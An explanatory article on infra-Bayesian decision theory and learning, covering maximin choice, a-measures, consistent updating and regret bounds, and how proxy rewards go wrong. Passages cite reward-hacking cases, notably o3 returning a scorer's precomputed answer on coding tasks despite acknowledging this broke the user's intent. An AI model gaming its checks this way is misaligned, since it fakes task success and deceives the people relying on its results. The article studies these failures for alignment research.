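# Infra-Bayesian agents and misspecified rewards

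## Wrong reward functions and deciding under unknown odds

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to describe exactly. A conventional Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution over what may happen and chooses the course of action with the best average result. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of distributions, judges each course of action by its average result under the distribution least favourable to it, and chooses the one that does best. AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published the theory in 2020 in a series that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel filled in the proofs and wrote everything up.

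AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. Engineers usually give such a system its goal as a number to maximise, but the number often rewards something they didn't intend. An agent that prepares for the worst could help when the goal might be wrong, depending on what it prepares for. Explaining this precisely requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error.

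### Agents, rewards and regret

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2025 tutorial by Brittany Gelb, uses the example of a bird in front of three levers. When the bird steps on a lever, a hidden mechanism either drops seeds, with a fixed probability for that lever, or does nothing. The bird is the agent, and the levers and their mechanism are the environment. Formally, an environment is a function that takes the history (every past action and what followed it) and the next action, and returns a probability distribution over what the agent observes. A policy is the bird's complete strategy, a function from histories to actions or to probabilities of actions. Two examples are "always step on Lever 3" and "try each lever ten times, then stay with the one that dropped seeds most often".

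A reward function turns outcomes into numbers, here 1 for seeds and 0 for none. Since the rewards may go on forever, the usual total gives later ones less weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward $r_t$ at step $t$, the score is

$$(1-\gamma)\,(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots)$$

where the factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. Write $J(\pi, \mu, R)$ for the score that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ under reward function $R$.

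Regret is the gap between a policy and the best policy for the same environment:

$$\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \mu, R) - J(\pi, \mu, R)$$

Suppose the three levers give a reward with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A bird that always steps on Lever 3 scores 0.2 on average, while a bird that knew the mechanism would score 0.8, so the first bird's regret is 0.6. A bird that starts out ignorant has to try poor levers some of the time, so it cannot avoid all regret. Theorists want a learning algorithm's regret to shrink towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and early mistakes weigh less.

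Some environments rule this out because they contain a trap, an action whose bad consequences the agent can never undo. In an example that Gelb takes from Marcus Hutter, the agent gets full reward forever if it first moves left and none forever if it first moves right. An agent that does not know which side is which cannot safely find out by experiment, since trying the wrong side forfeits all future reward.

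Both terms in the formula for regret use the same $R$. A policy can therefore have no regret and still be terrible if $R$ scores the wrong thing.

### Proxy rewards and true rewards

Gelb's tutorial takes it as given that the bird wants seeds. Suppose instead that a keeper built the levers to keep the bird healthy but scores it by seeds because they are easy to count, and that the seeds behind Lever 1 are mouldy. The true reward is the function that scores outcomes as the designers or users want them scored, which here means by the bird's health. The seed count is the proxy reward, the function that the agent actually receives or learns. Reward misspecification is a difference between the two, but some differences are harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore reserves the term for a proxy that ranks outcomes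 in a different order from the true reward.

Proxies of this kind are common in machine learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and unit tests as a proxy for working code. Such proxies are usually reasonable at first, but according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars regulate the flow among human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary human driving. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under ordinary driving.

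Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues define "badly" relative to a reference policy, a trusted or typical way of acting such as the human driving in the simulator. An agent has hacked the proxy if maximising it leads to less true reward than the reference policy earns. Their definition also requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Without that condition, an agent told to maximise the exact opposite of what people want would count as a reward hacker, even though the real problem is that its reward was never a plausible proxy.

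A small error in a proxy reward can do great damage. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) show this with a three-state example. In the first state, the agent earns nothing and its attempts to leave rarely succeed. Leaving takes it to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step, and from there it can reach a goal with a large reward $M$ before it returns to the start. The right policy is to keep moving. But a designer might reason that the stepping stone is a good place to be and give it a proxy reward of $M/20$. Suppose $M = 1{,}000$ and each attempt to leave the first state has a 1% chance of success. A round trip then takes about 102 steps and earns a proxy reward of 1,050, or roughly 10 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 50 per step. So the agent stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst that any policy can do. A theorem in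 the same notes extends this result to any fixed degree of this confusion between means and ends, provided $M$ is large enough and the chance of leaving the first state is small enough.

Van Roy recounts a similar result from a 2017 experiment. Paul Christiano and colleagues learned a reward function from people's choices between short clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The agent trained on this reward function stalled at the top of the ladder.

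Developers of language models learn much of their reward in this way. They show people two answers to the same prompt $x$ and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model $r$ so that the probability of a person preferring answer $y$ to $y'$ rises with the difference $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The prompt is the state, the language model's answers are the actions, and the fitted $r$ is a proxy whose weaknesses training can exploit.

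OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an unusually clear case of a faulty proxy. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a selectable, playful "Nerdy" personality. An audit compared answers to the same problems with and without creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets the signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". During training, the habit also grew outside that setting at nearly the same relative rate, which OpenAI thinks was partly due to reusing the model's own outputs as training data. OpenAI removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and developed the same habit.

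The harm was slight, and nothing in OpenAI's account shows that answers became worse overall, so this is a clearer example of misspecification than of reward hacking in the strict sense. It is useful because the designers had access to everything and still learned of the error only from the behaviour it produced.

### Bets without exact odds

Nobody at OpenAI could have put a sensible probability beforehand on the company's style reward favouring goblins. When an agent has no grounds to assign probabilities, economists call its uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard illustration. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. A second urn also holds 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. A bet pays 100 dollars if you correctly guess the colour of the ball drawn. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but would much rather bet on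 the first urn.

No single probability distribution can justify preferring the first urn for both colors. A person who prefers black from the first urn to black from the second must give black in the second urn a probability below one half. By the same reasoning, red must also have a probability below one half, but the two probabilities have to add up to one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave such preferences a mathematical foundation. Their agent considers a closed convex set $C$ of probability distributions, which the literature on imprecise probability calls a credal set. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary. "Convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members, which costs nothing here, because the expected value of a mixture always lies between the expected values of its parts and so cannot change the worst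 case. The agent values an option $f$ at

$$\min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

where $u$ is its utility function, and picks the option with the highest value. This is the maximin rule.

With only two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy gives the example of a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. Suppose that is the chance of drawing a black ball, and a ticket pays 100 dollars on black. The ticket is worth between 30 and 45 dollars on average, depending on the true share of black balls. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over the interval values it at 37.50 and will buy it for 35. The maximin agent values it at 30 and refuses. The same agent won't sell the ticket for 35 either, because the worst case for a seller is a 45% chance of black. It does not trade at any price between 30 and 45 dollars, and a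 wider interval would make it refuse a wider range of prices.

Randomising can help an agent of this kind. If the agent knows nothing about the urn, a bet on either colour has a worst-case expected payoff of zero. Letting a fair coin choose the colour raises this to 50 dollars, because the agent then wins half the time whatever the urn holds. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1986 working paper states this as an axiom, uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Under a second axiom, mixing both options with the same sure outcome never reverses the preference between them. Together with standard requirements such as transitivity and continuity, these axioms hold exactly when the agent behaves as if it followed the maximin rule for some $u$ and $C$. Gilboa and Schmeidler connect the result to Abraham Wald's minimax criterion in statistics,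 which minimises the largest expected loss, and distinguish it from minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from the best available option.

The theorem delivers many probability distributions and one utility function. The agent has doubts about the urn and none about wanting the 100 dollars.

### Unsure of the world or unsure of the goal

The expression $J(\pi, \mu, R)$ has two places where an agent might be mistaken: the environment $\mu$ and the reward function $R$. An agent can apply the maximin rule to either. Hedging over a set of environments $E$, with the proxy reward $\tilde R$ held fixed, means solving

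$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in E} J(\pi, \mu, \tilde R)$$

and hedging over a set of reward functions $\mathcal{R}$, in a known environment, means solving

$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, \mu, R)$$

Hedging over environments and hedging over reward functions can recommend opposite actions, although they look similar. Suppose the bird knows only that Lever 1 releases seeds between 70% and 90% of the time, and Lever 2 between 40% and 95%. Hedging over environments picks Lever 1, which has the better worst case. But Lever 1's seeds are mouldy, so the bird is guaranteed mouldy seeds at least 70% of the time. Caution about how often the levers release seeds doesn't account for mould. If the bird also hedges over two candidate reward functions, one that counts all seeds and one that counts only sound ones, Lever 1's worst case falls to zero and the bird switches to Lever 2.

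Infra-Bayesianism belongs to the first kind. Gelb's companion piece, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent "learning about an unknown environment and making decisions in pursuit of some goal", and the goal comes from outside. Kosoy and Appel wanted to avoid assuming realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This assumption fails for any agent in the real world, because the world is more complex than any model the agent could compute. They extend credal sets to environments that react to the agent's actions, and add bookkeeping to keep the agent's plans consistent as it learns. Most other work on robustness in reinforcement learning has the same focus. Laidlaw and colleagues note that it usually assumes an error in the model of the environment, and only sometimes an error in the reward. A more recent exception,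 *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains policies against a set of plausible rewards.

Formally, one could erase the distinction by treating the true reward as a hidden fact about the environment, so that a set of environments covers rewards as well. But while the bird can reduce its uncertainty about the levers by seeing whether seeds fall, nothing it sees reveals whether the keeper minds mould, so the keeper has to tell it somehow. Van Roy similarly argues that the story of King Midas, who lost his food and his daughter after wishing for a golden touch, could have ended well if the genie had been unsure of the king's reward function and had asked, before doing much damage, whether he really meant food too. The set must also include at least one reward that takes mould into account from the start, because otherwise the worst case will ignore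 mould too.

An agent can pursue the wrong reward even when it has information about the intended goal. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's model o3 cheating on programming tasks. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. Training had apparently produced a system that could tell the true reward from the proxy and pursued the proxy anyway. Hedging over reward functions can help only if the agent's choices depend on the whole set of candidates. In infra-Bayesian theory as Kosoy and Appel first set it out, the agent's choices depend on a set of beliefs about the world and a single reward function.

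## How an infra-Bayesian agent holds beliefs, chooses and updates

Kosoy and Appel wanted agents that could learn without realizability, the assumption in Bayesian learning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a list of hypotheses with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. If the true environment is on the list with a probability above zero and the agent sticks to one policy, its predictions will eventually match what it sees, by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. If the true environment is missing, the theorem does not apply, and the predictions may stay bad forever.

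### Worlds too large to model

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb illustrates the problem with a coin. An agent assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it predicts heads on the next flip with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips really alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half. The agent has missed the pattern, but no fixed bias would describe the flips better. The agent does much worse if the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After those 15 flips it has seen five heads and gives heads a 35% chance, just before a run of 16 heads. By the end of that run it gives heads a two-thirds chance, just before a run of 32 tails. Each stretch of bad predictions lasts about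 twice as long as the one before.

A longer list of hypotheses would handle this coin, but no list an agent could compute includes an exact model of the real world, which contains the agent's own hardware along with everything else. Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that an agent trying to improve itself has the same problem, because it has to reason about itself without a perfect model of itself.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a further difficulty that arises with other agents. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it. If Bob learns such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false.

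A reader of Gelb's post questioned whether an agent really has to be able to compute its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function labels every network with the size of either its largest group of mutually linked points or its largest group of mutually unlinked points. There is no known efficient way to compute either number in general. But an agent can find out which function it faces by submitting a single network of 100 points with every possible link, since the label will be 100 under the first function and 1 under the second. Another participant granted the point but thought such cases contrived, because nobody could write down a class of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that also contains an exact description of the universe. The case against realizability therefore rests partly on a judgement of plausibility, though it is hard to think of a realistic exception.

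### A bet that a Bayesian loses

A wrong model can cost an agent money even when the model gives the right odds for each separate fact. In Gelb's example, a powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-no questions, and for each one, yes and no are equally likely to be correct. Omega picks one question to ask, and the agent may bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

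Bob is a Bayesian. He has a single probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and he takes it for granted that his bet does not influence the answer. Whichever question he hears, either yes or no must then have a probability of at least one half, so a bet on it seems to be worth at least 5 cents (0.55 − 0.50 dollars). Bob always bets. But Omega knows the answers and can foresee how Bob would reply to each question. Bob's replies to both questions are right only a quarter of the time, and in every other case Omega asks one that he will get wrong. So his average result is

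$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 1.10 - \tfrac{3}{4}\times 1 = -0.475$$

or a loss of 47.5 cents per round. Bob wins the occasional round, but over a long series he is practically certain to lose. Gelb describes this as a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look acceptable but together lose money. Bob could escape by supposing that his reply changes the correct answer, which would be an odd thing to believe.

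Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. She agrees with Bob about the questions but has no single view of how Omega chooses between them. Her credal set allows for every way of choosing, including Omega always asking questions she will get wrong. Her worst case is a loss of 47.5 cents per round if she bets and zero if she declines, so she declines.

A fair coin improved the worst case for an agent betting on Ellsberg's urn, and it could help Ingrid too. If she tossed one after hearing the question and Omega could not foresee the result, she would win half her bets and make 5 cents a round. But infra-Bayesian theory does not assume that an agent has such a coin. Kosoy and Appel treat any random number generator as part of the environment, where it might be biased or readable by a predictor.

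### Hypotheses that leave things open

Ingrid's credal set fixes the odds on the questions and leaves Omega's behaviour open. Any infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave things open in this way. Kosoy and Pathak describe such a hypothesis as a partial specification of the environment, and imagine an adversary who may choose any environment that fits it. Kosoy and Appel give the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. If the remaining bits follow no rule that the agent could compute, the agent has no usable hypothesis that correctly predicts every bit, but the set of all distributions in which every other bit is 0 still contains the true one. An agent that learns to rely on this set can predict half of the sequence and decline to bet on the rest. The agent still needs a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis can be incomplete.

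Learning theorists also respond to unrealizable problems with agnostic learning, which makes no assumption about the environment and only requires the agent to do nearly as well as the best strategy in some fixed class. According to Kosoy and Pathak, this usually requires an infeasible amount of data in reinforcement learning, which is a reason to look for an approach between assuming realizability and assuming nothing.

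Credal sets are enough for an agent that makes a single decision. An agent that learns something and then decides again also needs to remember what it stood to gain in the futures that did not come about. Kosoy and Appel therefore replace the probability distributions in the set with a slightly richer object, the a-measure. Its simplest form appears in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), who built the first working agent of this kind. An a-measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda \geq 0$ is a scale and $b \geq 0$ is a constant. If $f$ is a function that gives every history a score between 0 and 1, the value of $f$ under the a-measure is

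$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

Roughly, $\lambda$ is the weight of the futures that are still open, and $b$ is the value the agent expected from futures that have been ruled out. For example, if $\lambda = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, a policy that scores 0.5 on average in the open futures is worth $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.6$. An ordinary probability distribution is an a-measure with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$.

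An infradistribution $\Psi$ is a set of a-measures. Its lower expectation is the lowest value that any of them gives:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \inf_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in\Psi}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\big)$$

Like a credal set, an infradistribution is closed and convex. It is scaled so that a score of 0 in every history has a lower expectation of 0, and a score of 1 in every history has a lower expectation of 1. What happens depends partly on what the agent does, so each policy has its own infradistribution, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. This is the maximin rule applied to a-measures instead of distributions. The worst case always occurs at one of the set's corners, so Aryal and colleagues' program stores only the corners.

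An agent can combine two infradistributions in either of two ways. Suppose that under one hypothesis a lever drops seeds between 60% and 80% of the time, and under another between 10% and 50%. If the agent has grounds for giving them probabilities of three quarters and one quarter, it can form a weighted mixture. The worst cases are 0.6 and 0.1, so the lever is worth

$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.475$$

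If the agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities to the two hypotheses, it can form a Knightian union, which puts the a-measures from both into one set without weights. The lever is then worth only 0.1. Aryal and colleagues' agent can nest these operations, for example by taking a union of several mixtures.

### Which disasters the agent prepares for

An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses. It applies the maximin rule only within each hypothesis, then takes a weighted average of the results. This lets it act even though almost any action could conceivably end in disaster.

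Suppose a bird must choose between stepping on a lever and staying on its perch, and has three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Worst case on the lever | Worst case on the perch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all can happen | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The lever drops seeds at least 60% of the time, and the perch has a few crumbs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A hawk may be watching the lever, and the perch has a few crumbs | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

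The lever is worth $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ and the perch $0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.10$, so the bird steps on the lever. If it had put all three hypotheses into a Knightian union, both options would be worth 0 and the bird would have no reason to prefer either.

The hypothesis that anything can happen has the largest weight, but it does not affect the decision because it gives both options the same worst case. The hawk hypothesis counts against the lever because, under it, the perch is safer. But it would keep the bird on its perch only if it had more than twice the weight of the reliable-lever hypothesis. In general, a possible disaster influences the agent when some hypothesis with enough weight makes the disaster more likely under one policy than another. A hypothesis that limits the probability of a disaster can reduce this influence, and observations that fit the hypothesis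 can increase its weight.

The agent remains pessimistic about whatever its hypotheses leave open, so the designer's choice of prior strongly affects how cautious it is. If the prior contains only vague hypotheses, the agent will treat many harmless things as possible threats. If the hypotheses are too specific, they may all be false, which is the old problem of realizability.

### Updating without dropping the plan

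Updating is harder with a set of distributions than with one. Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, the obvious method, can make an agent abandon a good plan for no good reason. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) show this in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, using a version of another puzzle by Ellsberg.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent bets on red or on black, and a winning bet pays 1. In one version of the game, a yellow ball pays nothing. In another, it pays 1 whichever bet the agent has made. Before the draw, the worst-case expected payoffs are:

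| | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow pays nothing | 1/3 | 0 |
| Yellow pays 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The agent should therefore bet on red if yellow pays nothing and on black if yellow pays 1. Most people make the same choices, preferring the bet with known odds in each case.

Suppose someone draws a ball and reveals only that it is not yellow, and the agent can still choose its bet. If the agent updates each distribution separately, the chance of red lies between 1/3 (if the other 60 balls are all black) and 1 (if they are all yellow). The chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the agent bets on red in both versions of the game, which reverses its plan in the version where yellow pays 1.

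Yet the agent had already planned for this news. It knew from the start that its bet would matter only if the ball was not yellow. Switching to red lowers its worst-case expected payoff, as judged before the draw, from 2/3 to 1/3 of the prize. An agent that foresaw the switch would pay up to a third of the prize to be held to its original plan. The reversal doesn't require complete ignorance about the other balls. In Hanany and Klibanoff's own example, the chance of each uncertain colour is between 1/4 and 5/12. After the same news, the worst-case chance is 4/9 for the known colour and 3/7 for the uncertain one, so the agent still switches.

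The switch happens because separate updating leaves out how well the agent would have done if the ball had been yellow. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, the worst case for a bet on black is an urn with no black balls. But that urn has many yellow balls, so before the draw it was very good for an agent with a prize on yellow. Hanany and Klibanoff want updating to be dynamically consistent, meaning that a plan that was best beforehand is still best when an event it covers occurs.

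Infra-Bayesian agents achieve this by keeping the value of the lost branch. Let $L$ be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, let $g$ be the score of each history under the agent's plan, and write $\mu(\cdot)$ for an expected value under $\mu$. As Aryal and colleagues set it out, the update changes each a-measure as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

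The agent keeps only the part of the distribution that fits the observation and adds to $b$ the score it expected in the other branches. It then shifts and rescales the whole set so that a constant score of 0 is worth 0 again and a constant score of 1 is worth 1. This changes the value of every option in the same way, so it never affects their order.

In the urn, let $q$ be the proportion of black balls, which may be anything from 0 to 2/3. The proportion of yellow balls is then $2/3 - q$. When yellow pays 1, the news that the ball is not yellow moves $2/3 - q$ into the constant, and the bets are worth:

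- red: $\tfrac13 + \big(\tfrac23 - q\big) = 1 - q$, which is 1/3 in the worst case
- black: $q + \big(\tfrac23 - q\big) = \tfrac23$, whatever $q$ is

So the agent bets on black, as planned. When yellow pays nothing, the constant is zero, red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent bets on red, again as planned. If it knew $q$ exactly, the constant would add the same amount to both bets and wouldn't affect the choice, which is why a Bayesian with a single distribution can forget about lost branches.

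The weights of the hypotheses change too. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis gains weight if it gave the observation a higher probability than its rivals did. The infra-Bayesian rule replaces this probability with the lower expectation if everything after the observation scored 1, minus the lower expectation if it all scored 0. For a single distribution, this difference equals the observation's probability. If nothing after the observation could change the worst case under a hypothesis, the difference is zero and the hypothesis loses all its weight.

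The idea behind this update rule is older than infra-Bayesianism. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) defined a family of rules that compare options while holding fixed what the agent would have received if the event had not occurred. The infra-Bayesian rule sets that payoff to what the agent's own plan would have earned. But the maximum likelihood rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed for sets of distributions can make an agent abandon its plan. It keeps only the distributions that made the observation most likely. In the urn, that leaves only the case with no yellow balls, so the agent bets on black in both versions of the game, even though it had planned to bet on red when yellow pays nothing. Hanany and Klibanoff avoid this by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, chosen according to the plan and the available options. *Updating Ambiguity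 Averse Preferences* extends this approach to other decision rules, including minimax regret. Kosoy and Appel added the a-measure and the connection to agents that learn by acting.

All these ways of keeping to a plan make the agent's choice depend on payoffs it can no longer receive, which violates a principle economists call consequentialism. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020) reports an experiment in which people chose bets on a similar urn both before and after receiving a signal. Most of those who were indifferent to unknown odds kept to their plans and ignored payoffs they could no longer receive. Most of those who disliked unknown odds failed to do at least one of these. The case for keeping to the plan is strong for an artificial agent. Its designers can calculate a policy's worst case in advance, but the result is of no use to them if the agent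 later switches to a different policy.

Some environments respond to the agent's whole policy, not just its actions. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts 10 dollars in an opaque box if it foresees that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A transparent box always holds 1 dollar, and the agent may take both. Kosoy and Appel represent such a problem as a set of ordinary environments, one for each possible prediction, and add an artificial rule that gives the agent an enormous reward, called Nirvana, if it acts against the prediction. This makes every environment with a false prediction very good for the agent, so the worst case is always one with a true prediction. Taking only the opaque box is then worth 10 dollars and taking both is worth 1, so the agent takes only the opaque box. The method can handle any problem of this type if Nirvana is infinitely good,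 but the mathematics becomes awkward. Making Nirvana only the highest ordinary reward forever fits learning theory better but covers fewer problems.

### A wrong reward inside a belief

The update rule also means that errors in the reward function can do harm in a new way. The score $g$ comes from the agent's own reward function, so the constant $b$ is calculated from the proxy reward. Suppose that in the urn game the proxy reward pays 1 for a yellow ball, while the true reward pays nothing for it. Once the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, this error doesn't affect the choice of a Bayesian agent with a single distribution, because what yellow would have paid adds the same amount to both bets. But the constant leads the infra-Bayesian agent to bet on black, whereas with the true reward it would have bet on red. Under the true reward, its worst-case payoff as calculated before the draw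 falls from 1/3 to 0.

Designers who discover such an error partway through have to give the agent a better reward function for the future and also recalculate the constants from its original beliefs and a record of its observations. Hedging over environments does not expose the error, because the agent uses the same proxy reward to calculate the constant in every a-measure.

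## What infra-Bayesian performance guarantees say when the reward is wrong

An agent can update its beliefs correctly and still do badly, for instance because it never tries the best lever. Learning theorists therefore try to prove that an agent's regret becomes small in every world it might face.

### Learning a class of environments

A class of environments is learnable if an agent that doesn't know which of them it is in can still do nearly as well as possible, given enough time. More exactly, there must be a policy $\pi_\gamma$ for each discount factor $\gamma$ such that, for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

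$$\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \mu, \tilde R) - J(\pi_\gamma, \mu, \tilde R) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } \gamma \to 1$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward.

Gelb's levers are a bandit, an environment in which each observation depends only on the action just taken. Any class of bandits is learnable by an agent that mostly repeats the action with the best average so far and tries the others more and more rarely.

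A policy that learns a class may behave absurdly outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) shows this with a deliberately foolish policy. Suppose one action has a loss of 0 per step, another has a loss of 1, and the agent sees a 0 or a 1 after each step. The policy takes the worse action for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches to the better one forever once they don't. In a bandit, the alternation soon breaks. The chance that it lasts 20 steps is at most one in a million, and the policy takes the worse action fewer than three times on average. Its regret therefore goes to zero in every bandit, so it learns the whole class of bandits. But in a world where the observations always alternate, it incurs a loss of 1 per step forever.

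Adding the alternating sequence to the class fixes this failure, but other failures are still possible. One example involves the sequence with a 1 at every position not divisible by a square number larger than 1 (positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on). The rule is simple, but no environment with a finite number of hidden states is likely to follow it for long. A policy can learn all the usual environments of that kind and still fail whenever it encounters this sequence.

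Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived, since it is unclear why training would produce such a policy. Choosing the policy with the best average result under some prior helps in simple cases, but Matolcsi describes a prior under which even that agent is easy to fool. The agent observes a promise, spelled out in Morse code, of a large reward later if it keeps taking the costly action. The reward never comes, but the agent then observes an apology and a new promise, and it complies for a substantial part of its life.

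### What a regret bound guarantees

Many environments can fit an infra-Bayesian hypothesis $h$. The value that $h$ guarantees is the best worst case among them:

$$V_h = \max_\pi \; \min_{\mu \text{ fits } h} J(\pi, \mu, \tilde R)$$

A policy's infra-Bayesian regret under $h$ is the amount by which its own worst case falls short of $V_h$. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there are policies $\pi_\gamma$ whose regret goes to zero under every hypothesis in the class as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If a policy's regret under $h$ is at most $\varepsilon$, then

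$$J(\pi, \mu, \tilde R) \;\geq\; V_h - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \mu \text{ that fits } h$$

If the true environment satisfies a hypothesis, the agent gets at least the value that hypothesis guarantees, minus a small loss from learning. If the environment satisfies several hypotheses, the highest of their guaranteed values applies.

Suppose a hypothesis puts Lever 1's chance of dropping seeds between 70% and 90% and Lever 2's between 40% and 95%. The guaranteed value is 0.7, from Lever 1. If Lever 2 really drops seeds 95% of the time, a bird that stays on Lever 1 and gets 0.7 has no regret under this hypothesis, although it could have had 0.95. It would have to do better if its hypotheses included one in which Lever 2 drops seeds at least 90% of the time. The benchmark is deliberately modest. The alternative is to compare the agent with the best action in hindsight, but Appel and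 Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite an earlier result that this kind of regret must grow exponentially with episode length in some robust environments.

The infra-Bayesian guarantee rules out some of the failures that classical learning allows. Suppose that the agent loses 3 for each 1 it observes and another 1 each time it takes the costly action. Under one hypothesis, every position divisible by 4 or 9 holds a 0, and the other positions are unconstrained. An adversary bound by this hypothesis can put a 1 in at most two thirds of the positions, so an agent that always takes the free action loses at most 2 per step. If the agent instead takes the costly action whenever it sees the square-based sequence, the adversary can produce that sequence, which fits the hypothesis and has a 1 in about 61% of positions. The agent then loses $0.61 \times 3 + 1$, or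 about 2.8 per step, so its regret is about 0.8 per step forever. A policy that learns this hypothesis therefore can't fail in this way, even though the hypothesis describes only part of the sequence.

### The bounds proved so far

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies problems with a large or infinite number of actions. In one example, which Kosoy calls extremely simplistic, an agent sets a city's traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed number of trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average total but not the split. Each day the agent observes the traffic and calculates its reward, which is minus the total time drivers spend waiting at red lights.

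Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value and repeats the best action under it until the average outcome allows a substantial cut in the set. If the hypothesis was too optimistic, the outcomes let the agent narrow the set. Otherwise, the agent earns about what the hypothesis guarantees. Over $T$ rounds, the total regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce the bound on average regret per round about tenfold. If a clear gap separates good actions from bad ones, the total regret grows only like the logarithm of $T$.

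These rates depend on strong assumptions. All the hypotheses must fit into a space of limited dimension, and each may constrain only the average outcome, through linear equations. For example, a hypothesis can specify the average total number of trips, but it can't just set a minimum. For one family of inequalities in 21 dimensions, Kosoy's lower bound implies that regret grows at least like $T^{0.9}$, so a thousand times as many rounds would at best halve the average shortfall. The agent also usually needs to observe more than its reward, such as the traffic on each road, because a linear equation about a single number either fixes that number or leaves it completely open. It then computes its reward from these observations, using a formula it knows in advance.

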